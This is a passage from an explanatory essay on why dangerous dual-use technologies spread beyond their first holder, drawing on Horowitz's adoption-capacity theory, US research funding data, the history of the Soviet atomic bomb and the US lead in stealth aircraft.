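# Why a dangerous technological breakthrough rarely stays with one state

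## How capabilities spread, and who pays for the research now

A dual-use technology has civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Enrichment plants can supply power stations or bombs. The laboratory methods behind a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a program that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or thieves exploit them. States that gain such a capability first usually want to keep it to themselves, but most fail. A second state, a company or an armed group has it within years, and in some recent AI cases within months.

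Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users by any route, lawful or not. Proliferation is the diffusion of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. The lead time is the time between the first holder's success and the second holder's, and it depends largely on the bottleneck, the input that a follower finds hardest to obtain. For a nuclear weapon the bottleneck is enriched uranium or plutonium. For a jet engine it is the skill of the people who build it, and for a large AI model it is mostly compute, the computing power used in training. Bottlenecks can change. A finished AI model is a file, and someone who steals or downloads it needs far fewer computers to run it than it took to train it.

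### Drafting off the leader

A follower often reaches a capability sooner or more cheaply because someone else reached it first. It drafts off the leader, like a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream to keep the same speed with less effort. How much time or money the follower saves depends on what it can learn or take from the leader, which it can do in roughly six ways.

When a leader succeeds, a follower can learn at least that the technology works. Suppose there are five possible methods, each equally expensive to try, and all five may fail. The leader has to fund the search without knowing whether any of them will work. Once it succeeds, the follower knows that at least one does, and can commit funds and people without fearing that the goal is impossible. The follower still has to find the method, and if exactly one of the five works and it tries them in random order, it will pay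 for three attempts on average. Proof that the technology works therefore removes the risk of a wasted programme but leaves the follower with most of the research cost. If the follower can observe the product, it learns somewhat more, because the product's shape, speed or behaviour narrows the search. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, lists espionage and imitating a technology's observable principles as ways to copy an advance that has no commercial version.

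A published paper that names the working method spares followers the search, cutting those three attempts to one. Inventors rely on published research: US patents issued in 2024 cited scientific articles about 642,000 times, and 56% of those citations were to work by foreign authors, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). But much laboratory and factory work also depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey. A follower with only the paper may spend years acquiring it.

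People carry that skill with them. A follower that hires an experienced engineer saves the time its own staff would have spent making the same mistakes. Many people could carry it. Temporary visa holders earned 61% of the doctorates that US universities awarded in computer and information sciences in 2024, and 54% of those in engineering. The National Science Board found that about two-thirds of visa holders who earn science and engineering doctorates are still in the United States ten years later, so about a third have taken their training elsewhere. These figures cover general expertise and don't show how many people leave with a particular secret.

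Buying a weapon spares a state nearly all the work of making one, including the research, the design and the factory. But the purchase doesn't give the buyer the ability to make another, and a seller who controls the spare parts keeps some control over the weapon's use. Sales also spread technologies that people don't usually think of as weapons. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move and mass troops faster, but merchants also wanted fast shipping, and commercial demand produced dense rail networks around the world. Horowitz points out that no country could keep a lasting advantage in railways.

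Stealing a technology can save a state almost as much research as buying it, depending on what it takes. Stolen designs spare the follower the experiments behind them, and the Soviet Union used espionage in this way for its atomic bomb. In reverse engineering, the follower works back to the design from a finished product it has bought, captured or found. This shows what to build but often not how to build it. An engineer can measure a turbine blade to the micrometre, for example, without learning how the maker cast it. With software, a copy of a working program is the product itself, so whoever obtains one can run it that day.

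The last route is to copy the product's outputs, which requires no access to its inner workings. In AI, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. The follower opens an account, sends the stronger model many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the work of producing good examples, which would otherwise take paid experts or a lot of computing. The follower still needs a reasonably capable model to start from and compute for the training.

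### Adoption-capacity theory

A state can obtain a technology by any of these routes and still get little out of it. Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money and organisational change it requires, and that these requirements also shape its effect on the balance of power. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying capability comes from commercial industry or exists only for the military. The organisational requirement depends on whether the innovation disrupts what members of a force see as their purpose, which Horowitz calls the "critical task", or lowers the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

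The aircraft carrier demanded a lot of both. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its officers had made their careers on battleships and saw the carrier as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for battleship guns. The Japanese and US navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Other countries could then see what to copy, but this helped them little. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz judged that in 2018, after two decades of work, China's navy was only just building real competence.

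An innovation that is merely expensive favours states that are already rich, but one that also requires reorganisation can end their lead, because the leading military has the most people with a stake in the old way of fighting. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. Horowitz sees the same resistance to change in the US military's decision not to fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot.

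Horowitz built the theory for national militaries, and it needs some adjustment for non-state groups, meaning armed, criminal or terrorist organisations outside government. A criminal gang has no senior officers whose careers depend on older weapons. If the theory is right, cost and skill should therefore hold such groups back much more than organisational habit does, and a capability that becomes cheap and simple should reach them quickly. Any account of this kind also risks being circular. Horowitz concedes that, for explanations based on military culture, it can be hard to measure an organisation's ability to adopt a technology until it has tried.

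### Horowitz's argument about private AI

When Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018, he looked only at narrow systems, each of which did one task, such as playing Go or labelling images. He considered AI an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. It has commercial uses in shopping, agriculture and stock trading, so companies in many countries have a reason to build it and to copy one another. They sell it across borders, and some give parts of it away, as Google did in 2015 when it made its TensorFlow software open source. If the algorithms that militaries want are similar to civilian ones, a government can get them from its own firms. The first state to adopt an application then gains only a brief advantage, because a rival with a healthy commercial sector soon catches up.

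He expected such a contest to resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry in steel, chemicals and electricity more than the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes. Several countries were near the front of that industrial rivalry, and being first in a given process did little to determine military power.

The argument has an exception for uses with no civilian market. An algorithm that coordinates a whole military operation at machine speed has no obvious commercial counterpart, so a state trying to catch up would have to steal the technology or work from what it could observe. Even where a civilian version exists, as with image recognition, a military version needs protection against hacking, spoofing and electronic warfare that civilian users can mostly do without. Horowitz expected first movers to gain larger and longer-lasting advantages in these uses, and the competition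 to be mainly among the United States, China and Russia. He named stealth aircraft as the extreme case of a purely military technology, but also called them an outlier, uniquely hard to copy by the standard of the past few hundred years.

The argument also depends on the cost of computing power, because training an advanced algorithm takes far more of it than running one. Horowitz reasoned that if computing became cheap, many countries could follow the innovators. If companies in most countries still couldn't afford it, AI would spread only by deliberate means such as trade, agreements between governments and espionage, and innovators would keep their lead for longer. He did not claim to know which would happen. The outcome depends on who pays for the research and how much it costs, and there are now eight more years of figures on both.

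### Who pays

The US federal government's share of the country's research and development (R&D) funding peaked at 66.8% in 1964, when business paid for 30.8%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2022). By 2020 the federal share was 19.5%. The latest official estimates, for 2024, are in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). In constant 2017 dollars, business funded $592 billion of the $792 billion total, and the federal government funded $148 billion, or about 19%.

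Federal R&D funding grew by about 2.1% a year after inflation between 1955 and 2020, while business funding grew more than twice as fast. As a share of GDP, federal funding fell from 1.86% in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024. Defence's share of federal R&D money also fell, from about 85% in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to about 49% now, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). Multiplied by the federal share of all R&D in each period, these figures mean that defence money paid for over half of American R&D in 1957 and pays for a little under a tenth today.

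The federal government remains the largest funder of basic research, with 40% of the total in 2024. Business paid for 87% of development, the work that turns knowledge into products, in 2020. Federal money therefore goes disproportionately to work that scientists publish, and business money to work that companies sell. Followers catch up through both the publications and the products.

Spending on AI has become very large. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the commentator Charles Fitzgerald's end-of-October tally of company guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon alone accounts for $220 billion. The US military's budget for research, development, test and evaluation was $210.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, including $65.5 billion from a 2025 law separate from the regular appropriation,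 according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). (The Department of War is a secondary name that the Department of Defense adopted in 2025.) The department has requested $343.7 billion for fiscal 2027, a total also given in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). More than a third of that request is mandatory funding outside the annual appropriations. The four firms' planned spending is about three and a half times the military's 2026 research budget and a little over twice its 2027 request.

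This comparison shows little beyond scale, because neither figure is strictly a research budget. The firms spend most of their money on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The military figure includes a good deal that statisticians do not count as R&D. *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives a preliminary count of $89.2 billion in R&D out of the $141.4 billion total for fiscal 2025. A narrower comparison puts the military ahead. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, nearly three-quarters of what the military spent on all R&D in fiscal 2025.

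On Horowitz's argument, these figures are evidence both for rapid spread and for first movers keeping their lead. Private companies pay for the leading work, as his case for rapid spread requires. But hardly any other company, and few governments, could spend $720 billion in a year, and he expected first movers to keep their lead if the hardware was expensive. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the leader's spending a follower can avoid. If the follower has to repeat all of it, the leader's position is fairly safe. If it can train on the leader's outputs, or download a model that someone else has published, it avoids most of that spending. Followers have matched some recent models quickly, which suggests that this happens.

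### Why a state cannot easily classify what a firm invents

In the early Cold War the US government could keep much dangerous research secret because it had paid for it. It wrote the contracts, owned the results and chose who worked on them. Classification rules reflect that arrangement. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limited classification to information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. An invention that a company makes with its own money normally can't be classified. Some laws go further. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 the government can order secrecy for a patent application, but that does not help if the company has already published the invention or never tries to patent it. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 restrict data on nuclear weapons by subject rather than ownership, but Congress wrote that rule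 for a single field that had almost no private industry at the time.

Even a broader law would leave practical difficulties, and timing is probably the worst of them. Officials have to recognise that a result is dangerous before it is published, but general-purpose research gives them little warning. A method for finding errors in programs, for example, looks like ordinary engineering until someone uses it to attack a power grid. After publication, there are copies on computers in dozens of countries, and an order to one company cannot retrieve them.

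Secrecy would also reduce the income that pays for the research. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua. They are building data centres because they expect customers, many of them abroad. A government that banned the sale of the resulting products would have to pay for the research itself or accept slower progress. Some officials may want slower progress, but it would give up the lead that secrecy was supposed to protect.

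Classified work also requires a security clearance, which the United States ordinarily grants only to citizens. According to the National Science Board, about 46% of the country's science and engineering workers with doctorates in 2023 were born abroad, and about 45% of foreign-born science and engineering workers at all education levels were not citizens. A laboratory that became classified overnight would lose part of its workforce, and some of those people would take their tacit knowledge to a competitor.

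A government can classify only the research within its reach. In the period after the Second World War, the United States funded as much as 69% of the world's research and development. By one estimate, it carried out 29% in 2024, and China carried out 30%. If several laboratories in different countries are close to the same result, secrecy in one of them keeps the result from the others only until they finish their own work, which may not be long.

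Secrecy is still possible. A government can commission secret work from a private contractor and own the results, and it can restrict exports without classifying anything. A company may also withhold a dangerous product, but that is the company's decision. Otherwise, the military has to "court and adapt innovation, rather than drive it", as the staff of War on the Rocks put it.

### Three measures

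A bomb, a drone and a language model are very different objects, but three measures make it possible to compare how each one spread.

Lead time is the simplest in principle. It runs from the first holder's success to the second's, but success can be hard to define. For a weapon it might be the first test or the first unit ready for combat, and the two can be years apart. For an AI model it is usually the public release, because outsiders rarely know when a company first had the model working. Counting from the release therefore makes the company's lead look shorter than it was. A follower that conceals its own success makes the lead look longer.

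If the follower's cost divided by the leader's is below one, coming second was cheaper. Suppose the leader spent $100 million, including $60 million on methods that failed, and the follower went straight to the method that worked and paid $40 million. The ratio is 0.4. If the price of equipment had also halved in the meantime, the follower would have paid $20 million and the ratio would be 0.2, but the leader's work would explain only the drop from $100 million to $40 million. Published costs often cover different things, since one side may count its whole programme and the other only the last successful attempt. In such cases, the ratio gives at best an order of magnitude.

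The time to first use by a non-state group runs from the first holder's success to the first time an armed, criminal or terrorist organisation used the capability. It counts use rather than possession because possession is easy to claim and hard to verify. A group's version may be much cruder than a state's, so a date means little without a description of what the group could do. If no such group has used the capability, the figure is the time elapsed so far, which is only a minimum.

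## The atomic bomb: a four-year monopoly and nine nuclear states

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the four years and six weeks between those tests, the United States was the only country with the weapon.

The United States got little out of the monopoly. The American stockpile held nine weapons in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a book by the historian David Holloway. That was too few to threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew the numbers from a spy. Some people in the West talked of using the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe, but in Holloway's account nobody worked out how to do so. Stalin expected threats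 and took a harder line to avoid looking intimidated.

### What US officials expected

In their first forecast, in October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their forecast became less accurate with further study. By July 1948 they thought it "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950 but considered mid-1953 the most probable date, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. On 3 September an Air Force plane collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific, but the CIA's estimates office was so cut off from the scientists studying the debris that the office issued the mid-1953 date again on 20 September (Burr, 2009). President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. British intelligence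 had come closer, with a forecast of January 1951.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviets had. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes how the United States and Britain had bought up the richest ore outside the Soviet Union and restricted exports of related equipment. Pre-war geological surveys showed little usable ore on Soviet territory. In 1947 a source in an East German chemical works reported that it was sending the Soviet Union a processing material in quantities that only a large uranium programme could need. The analysts calculated that this implied more uranium than the geologists thought the Soviets had, but they kept the geologists' figure. They also assumed that the rest of the work would take about as long as it had in America, and they believed into 1950 that spying on the American project had given the Soviets nothing.

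Soviet planners expected the bomb too early. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, had first aimed for 1947, and Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, had to write to Stalin to explain the delay. The test came about two years after that target, but almost four years before the date Washington had considered most probable.

### What the Soviet programme gained from the American one

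Steury calls certainty that a bomb could work an "incalculable advantage". This knowledge probably mattered more to Soviet politicians than to Soviet physicists, who had studied the conditions for an explosive chain reaction since 1939. In October 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, as Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018. The German army was close to Moscow, and Beria suspected that the report was meant to trick the Soviet Union into wasting money. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but it stayed small, and in May 1945 its leaders were asking for only 400 more people. Stalin did not make the bomb the state's highest priority until two weeks after Hiroshima, nearly four years after the British report reached Moscow.

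The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch and a detailed description of the device the Americans tested the following month. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, decided to copy it because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to The Spectator.

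Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviets are fairly close. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years in a November 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Burr credits Soviet espionage as a whole with "a year or two". According to the summary of Holloway's book, the best estimates are that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, a saving of about two or three years. A 2019 review in the New Statesman goes further and attributes the 1949 test largely to Fuchs. He may account for the date, but the Soviet Union would have had a bomb a few years later without him. Its physicists were also good enough to use what he sent. A former KGB officer said in The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB* that scientists further from the answer could not have understood or assessed the stolen material.

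Some of the help was public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth on 12 August 1945 (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011), three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves let Smyth say which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought people would soon learn this from the newspapers, but he withheld the details. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, notes that critics at the time thought this was the wrong way round. They argued that a follower who knows the general plan will discover the details by trying to carry it out. Soviet translators read the report closely enough to compare its editions, and their version includes a sentence about a reactor problem that the Americans had cut from the second edition.

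The time saved by the Smyth Report is harder to estimate. Spies had already sent much of its contents, and the Soviets did not use it to save money by choosing one production method, since they pursued them all at once, as the Americans had. Its advantage over the stolen papers was probably that anyone could read it. Kurchatov had to hide the source of his intelligence from most of his colleagues, so he presented it in meetings as his own ideas and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. The Smyth Report was sold openly in Russian, and the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy in a labour camp.

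None of this gave the Soviet Union any uranium. In August 1945, Holloway says, its leaders didn't know where they would get it. Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supply. But a Soviet team searching occupied Germany had found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of their occupation zone. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The American Manhattan Project had employed roughly 130,000 at its peak. That figure leaves out the miners in the Belgian Congo who dug much of the project's ore, so the two aren't fully comparable, but they are no evidence that coming second saved the Soviets labour.

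These savings can't simply be added together. A bomb design is useless without material to put in it, and some of the worst Soviet delays were in making that material, including a year-long shutdown of one production reactor. If the plutonium was the last thing to be ready, having the design early may have saved less time than the usual estimates suggest. But the spies had also reported on how plutonium behaves when Soviet physicists had no samples to study, and that probably sped up production of the material too. Espionage seems to have saved about two years, although the need for uranium would have delayed the programme in any case.

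### Three physicists and a library

By the 1960s, much more physics had been published. After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would be next to build one. In spring 1964, Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, set out to learn whether such a state could design a bomb without access to secret information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified material on this Nth Country Experiment.

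The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read only unclassified publications, but they could request calculations on the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical support. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. They still needed security clearances, because the Atomic Energy Act made any weapon design they produced secret.

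The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of part-time work, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The two men had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers said that a government in a hurry might not share that preference. After Dobson and Selden had briefed officials around the country, James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the experiment's report, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

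The result is strong evidence that designing a bomb was not a major obstacle by then. But nobody built the device, so the verdict rested on the judgement of Livermore's own experts. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (Restricted Data, 2012), Wellerstein objects that a paper design is trivial compared with producing the material and assembling a weapon from it without being killed.

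The experiment's budget supports him. A plant to produce the plutonium was expected to cost about $60 million in the money of the day, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run it, while the design had taken only three people. The designers also recognised how much they had benefited from following the leader. The wartime scientists at Los Alamos had been more experienced and far more numerous, but they had started without knowing whether a bomb was possible.

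### Whether the skill could be lost

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh came close to the opposite view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that making these weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the physics would survive in textbooks, but the skill would be lost when the designers died. A later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention. In that limited sense, they argued, the world could uninvent the bomb.

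*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) summarises, for newspaper readers, research based on history and interviews with American designers. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected design to be easy once they had the fissile material, and one of them advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the bomb, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer and produced a noticeably different bomb. By the 1990s the laboratories had programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but the designers insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. Only a few dozen Americans had enough experience to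 make those judgements.

The Soviet part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union spent much of the four years finding uranium and building an industry in a ruined country, so the delay does not isolate the effect of missing skills. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, describes an American case that comes closer. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, the new laboratory had the written knowledge of Los Alamos and was not held back by a lack of material, yet its first two test devices failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But the Livermore designers were deliberately trying ideas that Los Alamos had not used, so this case does not fully isolate the effect of missing skills either.

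The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Dobson and Selden designed a crude weapon on paper and did not have to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi were mostly describing what it takes to build weapons and maintain a modern arsenal, and they accepted that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis calls missing skill a "show slower". He expects a programme that lacks the skill to fail more often at first and take longer, but eventually to succeed if the state has enough time and money. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the steps that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

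### Help from governments, then from a salesman

Most later nuclear states had help. Britain had worked on the American bomb until Congress cut off cooperation in 1946. The Soviet Union assisted China until the two governments fell out at the end of the 1950s, and France helped Israel build a reactor. These suppliers were allies who helped for political reasons and could stop whenever the politics changed.

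China may later have gone further than any of them. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, in 1982 it gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks this barely sped Pakistan up because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb, even though the gift would seem to have solved the problems of designing one and getting the uranium. Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, although a test date is a poor guide to when a country could first have assembled one.

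Pakistan's enrichment programme owed much to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took Urenco's technology home in the 1970s and later sold it abroad through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed. The network sold for profit, so a state could buy the technology without having a nuclear ally. It offered Libya a complete system for producing weapons and supplied enrichment technology to Iran and North Korea.

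Libya shows how little a country can achieve by buying equipment. Dennis doubted that anyone there could have operated it, and pointed out that the Libyans would have depended on their supplier for every skill they lacked. It would also have been hard for them to complain if Khan sold them faulty goods. Libya gave up the programme in 2003 without having made a weapon. North Korea did build nuclear weapons, but it appears to have made its first bombs from plutonium, which the network did not sell. Iraq had the same difficulty as Libya with equipment it bought elsewhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered Iraq one of the most successful buyers, but it still hadn't produced enough material for one bomb by its defeat in 1991.

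Khan's sale of state secrets matters for proliferation because it could save years for a buyer with better engineers than Libya's. Iran had such engineers and built a large enrichment industry on designs like those he sold. But even Khan's network, the most ambitious private supplier on record, sold to governments, and its customers still needed factories, uranium and staff.

### Why only nine, and no armed group

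In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, so ten states have made the weapon in just over eighty years.

The usual explanation for why so few states have the bomb is that its material is hard to obtain. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute, observes that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, but governments can physically deny one another enriched uranium and the machinery to make it. He contrasts this with AI chips, which are sold openly. Making the material takes large plants, money, hundreds of workers and several years. A programme of that size is hard to hide, and its opponents can use the time to bargain,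 impose sanctions, sabotage equipment or bomb the plants. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

Scarce material only partly explains why so few countries have the bomb, since many more than nine could produce it. Germany and Japan have had the necessary industry for decades. They and most other states have promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and they accept international inspections. Many also have an American security guarantee, or judge that a bomb would harm their trade and alliances more than it would improve their safety. The difficulty of producing the material makes building a bomb slow and conspicuous, which gives diplomats time to persuade undecided governments. It does much less to stop a government that has made up its mind, such as North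 Korea's, which succeeded even though the country was poor and isolated.

The need for fissile material is close to an absolute barrier for a non-state group. A group that controls no territory has nowhere to put a reactor or an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal the material or persuade a state to hand it over. States guard their material, and a government that gave it away would risk retaliation if investigators traced the bomb back to it. No non-state group has used a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since the first test, and none is publicly known to have possessed one.

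It is less certain how much a lack of skill would hold terrorists back. Selden, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, thought a bomb was "certainly possible" for terrorists who were technically very capable and had a lot of resources. He had designed one himself from library books, so it would be unwise to rely on a group's ignorance if it ever obtained the fissile material.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

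Stalin had tried to keep the 1949 test secret. He did not know that the Americans could detect it, and according to Burr he wanted to avoid giving them a reason to speed up their own weapons work. After detecting the test, they did speed up that work.

Scientists at Los Alamos had been thinking since the war about a hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but the project had low priority. After the monopoly ended, Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against it. They argued that such a weapon would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that the existing American arsenal could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Supporters replied that the Soviets would build it whatever the United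 States did, and that coming second would be intolerable. Truman decided to go ahead on 31 January 1950. In April an interagency report known as NSC 68 called for a huge increase in military spending, and Burr names the loss of the nuclear monopoly as one of its causes.

The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American officials were reacting to the arsenal they expected it to have. Their last forecast of Soviet progress had been years too late, so they had reason to assume the worst.

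Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were right that Soviet work did not depend on an American decision. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* records that Kurchatov asked physicists to study the idea soon after the war, while the atomic bomb was still the priority. A rumour that the Americans were already building such a weapon had prompted him. So American restraint in 1950 might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and it's harder to know whether it would have delayed one.

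The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet device was much less powerful, and some historians do not count it as a true hydrogen bomb. By their stricter definition, the Soviet Union caught up in November 1955, three years after the American test, which was about a year less than it had taken with the atomic bomb.

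## The stealth fighter: a lead that lasted decades

The United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft for much longer than its atomic monopoly, which the Soviet Union ended after four years. The F-117 Nighthawk, an American ground-attack aircraft that is hard to detect by radar, became operational in 1983, though some accounts give 1987. No other country had its own stealth combat aircraft until China commissioned the J-20 in 2017, more than thirty years after the earlier date. The F-22 Raptor is a fairer starting point because, like the J-20, it was built to fight other aircraft. The US Air Force commissioned it in 2005, which makes the lead twelve years, about three times as long as the atomic monopoly.

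Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. A stealth aircraft's angled surfaces send most of the echo elsewhere, and its coatings absorb some of the rest. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the strength of the aircraft's echo, so cutting the range to a tenth requires cutting the echo to a ten-thousandth. When the echo is that faint, a small surface fault that would make no difference on an ordinary fighter can add noticeably to it.

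### Why stolen plans are not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explain the delay by the complexity of modern weapons. They start from economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness", the benefit a late industrialiser gets from what earlier ones have already learned. A state trying to match a leader's weapons gets this benefit only if it has the industry and trained people to use foreign knowledge, and if that knowledge can be transferred between countries. In their view, a major power around 1900 could count on meeting both conditions, but growing complexity has since made both much harder to meet.

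A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may be incompatible, for example because one overheats the other or disturbs its signals. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that do, and fixing one fault can cause another. The software has also grown, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the newer F-35.

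Early in the twentieth century, a country could meet such demands with its civilian factories. Carmakers began making aircraft engines during the First World War, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable one within a year. Few civilian factories could do the same now, because their own products have never required such precision. The John Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

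Tacit knowledge slowed bomb designers as well, but in an aircraft programme it is spread over far more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from that larger group could explain only a small part of the aircraft. Stolen plans record what the designers chose, but often not why they chose it or which alternatives failed in testing. A state that copies the plans but has to substitute a component may therefore not know what else depends on it. Factory workers also need skill, because three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil the F-117's stealth.

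Even the leader can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left. Gilli and Gilli also cite an estimate that restarting F-22 production, which ended in 2011, would cost $10 billion. Some of that money would presumably pay for tooling and new supplier contracts, so the figure is weaker evidence of lost skill than they suggest.

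Japan's F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16, is better evidence because Japan had lawful access, decades of cooperation with American arms makers and a superb electronics industry. Yet the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much to produce.

### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two states, a century apart, that tried to catch up with a military leader. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It was faster than older battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them, so it made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's.

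Germany seemed badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, resisted more capable ships because their cost threatened his political support. He had also obstructed German research on the turbines that drove the *Dreadnought*. German yards worked on outdated designs until late 1905, two years after hearing of the new type.

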